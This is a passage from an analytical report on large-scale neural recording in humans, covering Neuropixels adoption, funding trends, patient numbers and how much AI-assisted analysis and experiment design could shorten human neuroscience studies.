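What researchers learn from a recording grows more slowly than the number of neurons in it. Stevenson and Kording found that models that let neurons influence one another got better at predicting when a neuron would fire as the recording grew, while models that treated each neuron separately did not. The improvement was proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons, so each doubling added about the same amount. If the number of neurons doubles every 7.4 years, the predictions improve by that amount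 every 7.4 years. They should eventually stop improving, once a recording includes most of the cells that influence the neuron.

Larger recordings can still reveal what smaller ones miss. Urai and colleagues describe a survey of about 30,000 neurons in mice making decisions about what they saw. Signals related to the choice appeared in deep structures, including part of the midbrain, that earlier research on decisions had overlooked. Other large recordings showed that an animal's small movements, even fidgeting, affect activity across much of the brain. A researcher with a smaller recording could easily mistake such activity for part of the decision.

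Recording a modest number of neurons is sometimes enough to predict what a nervous system will do. In one experiment that Urai and colleagues describe, researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the isolated nervous system of a leech. A pattern in the neurons' combined activity predicted, earlier than any single neuron could, whether the nervous system would produce the signals for swimming or crawling. Stimulating a cell that contributed strongly to this pattern made crawling more likely. A good probe can record a similar number of neurons in a person, but our nervous system is far larger than a leech's, so a surgical team would need luck or a good theory to find the right ones.

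### From device to finding

A new device also takes time to produce findings. Neuropixels is the best recent example because it went from use in animals to use in people within a few years.

| Year | Step | Years since the probe's publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Engineers publish the probe | 0 |
| 2022 | Two American teams publish recordings from people | 5 |
| 2023 | A study of 685 neurons shows how they respond to speech sounds | 6 |
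| 2024 | A study finds neurons that reflect the sounds of planned words | 7 |
| 2026 | Surgeons publish the first human recordings with the 45 mm version | 9 |

The first finding about language therefore came six years after the device, but only about a year after the first reports from human surgery. Much of the earlier delay came from adapting a laboratory tool to a hospital. Brown and colleagues had similar problems with the longer probe. The manufacturer's holder was made of aluminium, which some hospital sterilisation departments don't accept, and it let the probe twist. The team 3D-printed a replacement that kept the probe straight and marked its depth in millimetres. Before each recording, staff also switched off nearby equipment or ran it on batteries to reduce electrical noise.

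The team has shared its designs with academic researchers, so other hospitals will not have to repeat this work. The longer probe has already progressed faster than the original. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* described the monkey version in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and the first human results followed in January 2026. If findings again take a year or two, the first should appear in 2027 or early 2028, soon enough for a project that needs its main results by the end of 2028.

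The original probe has also begun to produce results from deeper brain structures. The website Live in the Future describes a May 2026 *Nature* study in which researchers recorded 651 hippocampal neurons from seven patients under general anaesthesia. The neurons' activity distinguished nouns from verbs and predicted upcoming words. Researchers can therefore study some language processing in anaesthetised patients, who are easier to record than awake ones. But anaesthetised patients can't make choices, so such recordings are of little use for explaining judgement.

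Nine years after the probe was published, none of these human findings has passed the perturbation check. Some of the most informative human studies used other electrodes. The hidden-rule experiment used microwires, and Mass General Brigham describes the devices in Cai's study of conversation only as "ultra-fine electrode arrays". Those patients were in hospital for days, which gave researchers time for longer and more complicated tasks. Using a denser probe doesn't help if the task is too short to distinguish between two theories.

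### Money, patients and rules

Larger budgets alone cannot explain the growth in recording bandwidth. According to The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $4.2 billion on neuroscience in 2008 and $10.5 billion in 2024. Spending therefore grew 2.5-fold, while recording bandwidth grew about a hundredfold over the same period.

Funding cuts could still do serious damage, because experiments on people depend on trained teams, and a surgical research team that breaks up would take years to rebuild. Most of the neuroscientists who answered The Transmitter's survey expected recent US funding cuts to cause a major reduction in the scientific workforce, and some expected researchers to move to companies. The survey measured expectations, not actual departures.

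Private investment can replace some of the money. Merge Labs' $252 million equals about 2.4% of what the NIH spent on neuroscience in 2024, and a company can concentrate it on one device. But companies may not share their recordings, as Neuralink's case shows, so a funder could make data access a condition of support.

Recording from more patients would help sooner than adding more channels. A trial at the University of Colorado, listed on Tundra Space's *Neocortical Microarchitecture of Executive Function*, began in July 2025 and plans to record from 15 people who are awake during surgery for deep brain stimulation. It concerns executive function, the abilities people use to plan, stay on task and control their impulses. At 15 minutes of recording and 54 neurons per patient, the trial would produce less than four hours of recordings and cover about 800 neurons in total.

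Three more hospitals of the same size would quadruple those numbers without new technology. If patients vary at random, this would halve the uncertainty in an average result. Pooled recordings still can't show how the cells in one circuit work together, so the extra patients would be most useful for testing a specific prediction.

Research rules protect patients, which limits how much time anyone should try to save on them. Brown and colleagues asked for consent at a separate appointment and confirmed it on the day of surgery. Hospitals could save time elsewhere, for example by agreeing on shared protocols and equipment. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap* (2025) gives priority to testing less invasive devices in people and finding out why researchers have not adopted existing tools. The initiative also plans early discussions with the US Food and Drug Administration about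 gaps in the science behind regulation, though mainly for new treatments. Carrying out these plans will depend on future budgets.

### How much AI could speed up

*Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (Kording, 2011) predicted that better tools would shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. Much of this has happened in animal research. The NIH roadmap reports that the BRAIN Initiative's nine archives hold nearly 12 petabytes (12,000 terabytes), and that some single data sets exceed 300 terabytes. It also says that scientists spend more time preparing such data than making discoveries with it.

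AI is well suited to this work. In brain mapping, Zanichelli and colleagues report that new software has cut important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, so that proofreading a cubic millimetre now costs about as much as imaging it. For electrode recordings, the program Kilosort4 can separate spikes that overlap in time. *Live Spike Sorting of Large-scale Neural Recordings* describes a way to sort spikes during an experiment, using 384-channel recordings from two macaques. AI could also write and compare thousands of candidate models of a circuit, which would take a research group years by hand.

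Faster analysis shortens only part of a project. If analysis takes up a share *p* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

A four-year study might spend two years on approvals, surgery and recording, and two on analysis. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, the study would take 2.2 years, making it about 1.8 times faster overall. Even with instant analysis, it would take two years. The tenfold speed-up in analysis could still matter a lot, because a study that began in early 2027 would finish in early 2029 instead of at the end of 2030, after the three-year window had closed. It would also allow four rounds of experiments in ten years instead of two.

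The bottleneck could then move from analysis to experiments. Neuroscientists who study people can't arrange extra operations whenever they have a new idea, so if AI helps them produce ideas faster, untested ideas will accumulate.

Brain modelling has a similar problem. Zanichelli and colleagues say that current models are severely short of data and that recordings and wiring maps from the same animal are exceptionally rare. An AI system that proposed a thousand plausible models of a human circuit would be of limited use if researchers could test only two a year.

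AI could reduce this backlog by designing better experiments. The proposed stimulation experiment on hidden rules would need about 200 trials with each of two patterns to distinguish a 10% share of answers from a 20% share. At five seconds a trial, that takes 33 minutes, longer than most operations allow. If AI found a task for which two rival theories predicted shares of 10% and 50%, about 20 trials in each condition would be enough, which would take less than four minutes. Live spike sorting could help by letting software choose the next picture or sentence based on how the patient's neurons had just responded. But the theories would have to be precise enough to make different predictions, and few theories of human judgement yet predict what individual neurons will do.
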